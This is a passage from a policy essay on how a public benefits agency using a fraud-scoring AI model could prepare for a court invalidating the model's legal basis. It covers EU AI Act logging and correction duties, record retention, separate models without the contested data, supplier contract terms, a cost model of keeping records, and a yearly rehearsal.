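The AI Act will make some of this compulsory for high-risk systems, the most heavily regulated kind that it allows. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, which include decisions about public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the agency launched its model in November 2027 and kept its design unchanged, it could have almost three years before these duties applied.

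One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

Four articles matter most for reversal. They distinguish the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. The invented agency built the model it uses, so it is both provider and deployer.

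| Article | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can log events automatically throughout its life | Detailed log contents, except for remote biometric identification |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Claims that arrive after the logs have gone |
| 20 | The provider corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls a system that breaches the Act | Systems that lose their legal basis under another law |
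| 26 | The deployer keeps logs for at least six months and suspends a system that may present a risk | Telling people when a court later rules against the system |

For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the log to record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. Other systems' logs only have to help people identify risks, notice substantial changes and monitor the system. The agency's log could meet that standard without showing why a caseworker stopped a payment.

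Article 20 applies when a system does not conform to the AI Act itself, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. If a constitutional court strikes down the phone-records statute, the model may still conform to the Act, so Article 20 may not require anyone to correct it. Article 26 applies more broadly because the risks it covers include risks to fundamental rights. A deployer must also report serious incidents, which can include breaches of EU laws that protect those rights. The ruling might therefore oblige the agency to suspend the model and report the problem, but the Act does not require the agency to reopen any decision.

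One part of the European Commission's *Article 26* does provide for the loss of a legal basis. Police who use remote face recognition on recorded footage to search for a suspect generally need authorisation, which they can request up to 48 hours late. If the request is rejected, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use. Deletion protects the people in the footage, but it could also destroy a defendant's evidence that an arrest began with an unlawful search. The police must document each use in the case file, and that entry may be the only evidence left.

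### How long to keep the records

The six-month minimum for keeping records of whom a model scored is much too short for this purpose. Providers must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after it goes on the market, so an agency that kept only the minimum might still know how it had designed a model after losing the records needed to identify the people it scored.

The agency should instead decide how long to keep records based on the last date on which someone could bring a claim. Suppose it demands repayment in March 2028, the claimant makes her last payment in March 2031, and local law then gives her five years to sue. The agency should keep her record until March 2036, plus a few months in case court papers arrive late. It should also suspend deletion of any record that a pending challenge could affect. Even this would not cover every case, since Australia's apportioned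 debts were 19 years old on average.

Keeping records for this long conflicts with data minimisation, the GDPR principle that organisations should hold no more personal data than they need. A related rule limits how long they can keep it, and data protection law overrides the AI Act's six-month minimum. If the agency archived everyone's phone records for eight years in case a court objected to them, it would make the original intrusion worse. If the statute were struck down, the archive would lose its legal basis too, except for the limited right to keep data for legal claims. The archive therefore needs its own entry in the register.

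The agency can reduce the conflict by keeping less. If a claim scored below 80 and no action followed, a short entry is enough, and the agency can delete it fairly soon. It should keep a random sample of these claims for longer, because nobody can test a model for discrimination using only the people it flagged. Where a decision harmed someone, the agency needs the full inputs to rerun the score. A digital fingerprint can prove that a file hasn't been altered, but the file can't be recreated from it. An independent custodian could hold the key to the inputs, as with the sealed scores.

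### Separating the data that might fall

The law firm Locke Lord advises companies that fear a deletion order to consider keeping several databases, some with the higher-risk data and some without. The agency could also train a second fraud model without the phone records, which would cost little for a model of this size. Running both models on every claim would show how the phone records changed each score. A claimant who scored 93 with the phone records and 86 without them would have been above the threshold either way. If she scored 41 without them, she was flagged because of the phone records. When the ruling came, the agency could switch to the second model and would already have a list of people to contact.

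The second model should learn from the random checks where possible, so that the first model's choices don't influence it. A court may still give little weight to a score that no caseworker used at the time.

Training two complete versions of a large language model would usually be too expensive. Achille and colleagues suggest starting with a "safe core" of data that nobody will need to remove, then adding the rest as a small change to the model, which makes that data's influence easier to estimate and undo. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a modular language model. The researchers first trained a shared model on public data, then trained separate modules on closed datasets and merged them without further joint training. The operator can leave out a module when running the model, without retraining. Combining several modules also gave significantly better results.

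This approach works best when the doubtful data is a separate collection, such as one publisher's articles. It suits the agency less well because the agency's model compares phone and tax records. Switching off a module also does not affect text the full model has already written, or other models trained on that text.

### A fallback, and actions that can't be undone

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to let staff override an output or stop the system, and it mentions backup plans as a way to make systems robust. An agency that stops its model still has to process claims, so it needs another way to choose whom to investigate. Random selection is the easiest method to defend, since staff who rely on their instincts may discriminate, as DUO's staff did. One office could work this way for a week every quarter. The agency would then have figures on whether it can manage without the model,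 and could use them as evidence if it later had to tell a court that it cannot.

While a challenge is pending, the agency should avoid actions it can't reverse. It can refund money, but it can't easily return a flat to an evicted family or undo the effects of a guilty plea. It could delay enforcement, put any money it collects in a separate account, and ask prosecutors to postpone cases that depend on the phone records. It should also keep the new scores out of next year's training data and not lend the model to anyone else.

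These pauses should not apply to claimants' own requests. When Australia paused work on apportioned debts, it also paused 16,000 formal reviews and 6,000 requests for an explanation, according to the Department of Social Services. This delayed people who wanted to correct a debt as well as those avoiding one. The agency should keep handling reviews and let claimants repay early if they prefer.

### Terms for a supplier

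If the agency buys its next model, it will depend on the supplier for much of this. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a working document rather than an official position, is a reasonable starting point. The clauses require the supplier's data governance to cover where the data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. The supplier must keep the logs it controls during the contract, hand them over at the end, and destroy the public body's datasets on request. An optional clause requires it to help explain individual decisions, if necessary by providing the source code and training data.

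The clauses were not written to deal with a later court ruling, and they leave some gaps. The supplier has to correct a system that doesn't conform to the clauses, but a conforming system could still lose its legal basis. The duty to destroy datasets covers labelled and enriched versions, but probably not a model trained on them. The clauses also cover indemnities, according to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, but the parties still need to decide who pays for refunds.

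The agency should add terms to its supplier contract that require each side to tell the other within a few days if someone challenges a legal basis the system needs. The contract should also fix a price and deadline for retraining, because the agency will have little bargaining power after a ruling. The supplier should pay for refunds if it obtained its data unlawfully, and the agency should pay if a court strikes down the statute it relied on. A small supplier may need insurance to cover those refunds.

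A separate clause on derived models should require the supplier to list every model it builds from the agency's data or scores, and to apply any order to those models too. The supplier should place the same duties on its subcontractors, and the agency should place them on any other department that borrows a model. An independent custodian should hold a copy of each version used in decisions, since a supplier may retire a version or go bankrupt long before the last claim.

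### What the records are worth

Suppose the agency expects the model to contribute to 40,000 decisions over its lifetime, worth €1,500 each on average. If the agency loses and has no useful records, it may have to refund everyone. Refunds plus handling costs of €200 per case would total €68 million.

Suppose the records show the score was decisive in only 12,000 decisions. Refunding those costs €20.4 million, and screening all 40,000 files at €20 each adds €0.8 million, for a total of €21.2 million. Having the records therefore saves €46.8 million if the legal basis is struck down. If there is a 10% chance of that, the expected saving is about €4.7 million, or €117 per decision.

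If the score was decisive in D of N decisions, the average refund is r, and each file costs h to handle and s to screen, then the records save (N − D)(r + h) − Ns. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Saving if the basis fails | Value in advance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original example | €46.8m | €4.7m |
| 2% chance of invalidation | €46.8m | €0.9m |
| 30% chance of invalidation | €46.8m | €14.0m |
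| Score decisive in 36,000 decisions | €6.0m | €0.6m |
| Average decision worth €100 | €7.6m | €0.8m |
| Screening costs €300 per file | €35.6m | €3.6m |
| Handling costs €1,400 per case, as at DUO | €80.4m | €8.0m |
| Every decision falls, whatever the file contains | −€0.8m | −€0.08m |

The last row applies if, for example, the officials had no power to decide. In that case, screening the files does not reduce the refunds, and the agency wastes €0.8 million if it screens them before it knows the ruling's scope.

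The saving also depends on who loses when records are missing. The example assumes that the agency must refund anyone whose file can't justify the decision. If claimants instead had to prove that the score was decisive, an agency without records might refund almost nobody, and keeping good records would cost it money. Courts and legislatures can correct this incentive by requiring the agency to prove that it had grounds for the decision independent of the score.

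Of the €46.8 million saving, €42 million is refunds that the agency would otherwise pay to claimants. That saving is fair to taxpayers if those 28,000 people did owe the money. The saving in administration is only €4.8 million, which at a 10% chance is worth €12 per decision. Good records should still be affordable at that price if the software creates most of them automatically.

### Signs of failure, and a rehearsal

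A plan can look complete on paper and still fail. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. It also warns against treating an organisation chart as proof of oversight, because an auditor would want to know who can intervene and what would prompt them to.

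The agency should also worry if the independent ground has the same wording in every file, if its lineage records end where another department's begin, or if only one engineer can load last year's model. A register that hasn't changed for a year is another bad sign, unless someone can show they have been checking it.

A yearly rehearsal would expose many of these problems. One morning, a lawyer gives staff an invented judgment that voids the phone-records section from the start. The people who wrote the plan may only watch. By noon, staff should have switched to the model without phone records and found every place that still receives scores from the old one. To check that they found them all, the agency can add a few fictional claimants to its data several months before the rehearsal. If one of their scores appears in a live case file after staff have reported everything sealed, staff have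 missed a copy.

The next day, staff rerun 50 old scores using the stored models and inputs. If a new score differs from the original, the agency may have failed to keep the right version. Two reviewers then independently sort the same 100 decisions, and their disagreements show where the records are unclear. By Friday, one office should have processed a day's claims without any model, and the supplier should have answered an urgent notice.

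The agency should include the results in its budget. Suppose the reviewers find a provable independent ground in only 50 of the 100 files, instead of the expected 70, and each file costs €45 to check. The estimated cost of losing then rises from €21.2 million to €35.8 million, and the records are worth about €3.2 million in advance. A random sample of 100 could easily be wrong by ten percentage points either way. An error of that size equals 4,000 decisions, or €6.8 million, so the agency may want to check more files before relying on the estimate.

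### Whether planning encourages unlawful systems

A plan that makes losing cheaper could encourage an agency to take legal risks. Suppose that the model in the example above would save the agency €5 million over its lifetime. If losing would cost €68 million, deployment makes financial sense only when the chance of invalidation is below about 7%. With good records, losing would cost €21.2 million, and the agency could accept a chance of invalidation of up to about 24%. It would then use the model on people even though its own lawyers seriously doubted the law that allowed it.

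However, the calculation leaves out much of the harm. Someone who wrongly loses a benefit for three years may also lose her home, and a refund will not get it back. The agency should therefore have lawyers outside the project decide whether the legal basis is sound before anyone looks at the reversal budget. If they have serious doubts, the agency should ask the legislature for clear authority, or seek a ruling where the courts allow it. It can also compare its two models before launch. If the one without phone records finds nearly as many cases, there is little reason to use the phone records.

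The register can also discourage risky deployments because it records what the agency knew. A dated entry estimating a 40% chance of losing in court would make it harder for the agency to claim good faith later. Officials may respond by writing vague entries or by recording their doubts only in confidential legal advice. A legal duty to keep the register would help, especially if courts could count a missing or evasive entry against the agency.

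Many invalidations surprise the people who relied on the law, so refusing to plan for them would not prevent them. If only systems with a doubtful legal basis needed a plan, nobody would have made one for Australia's income apportionment.
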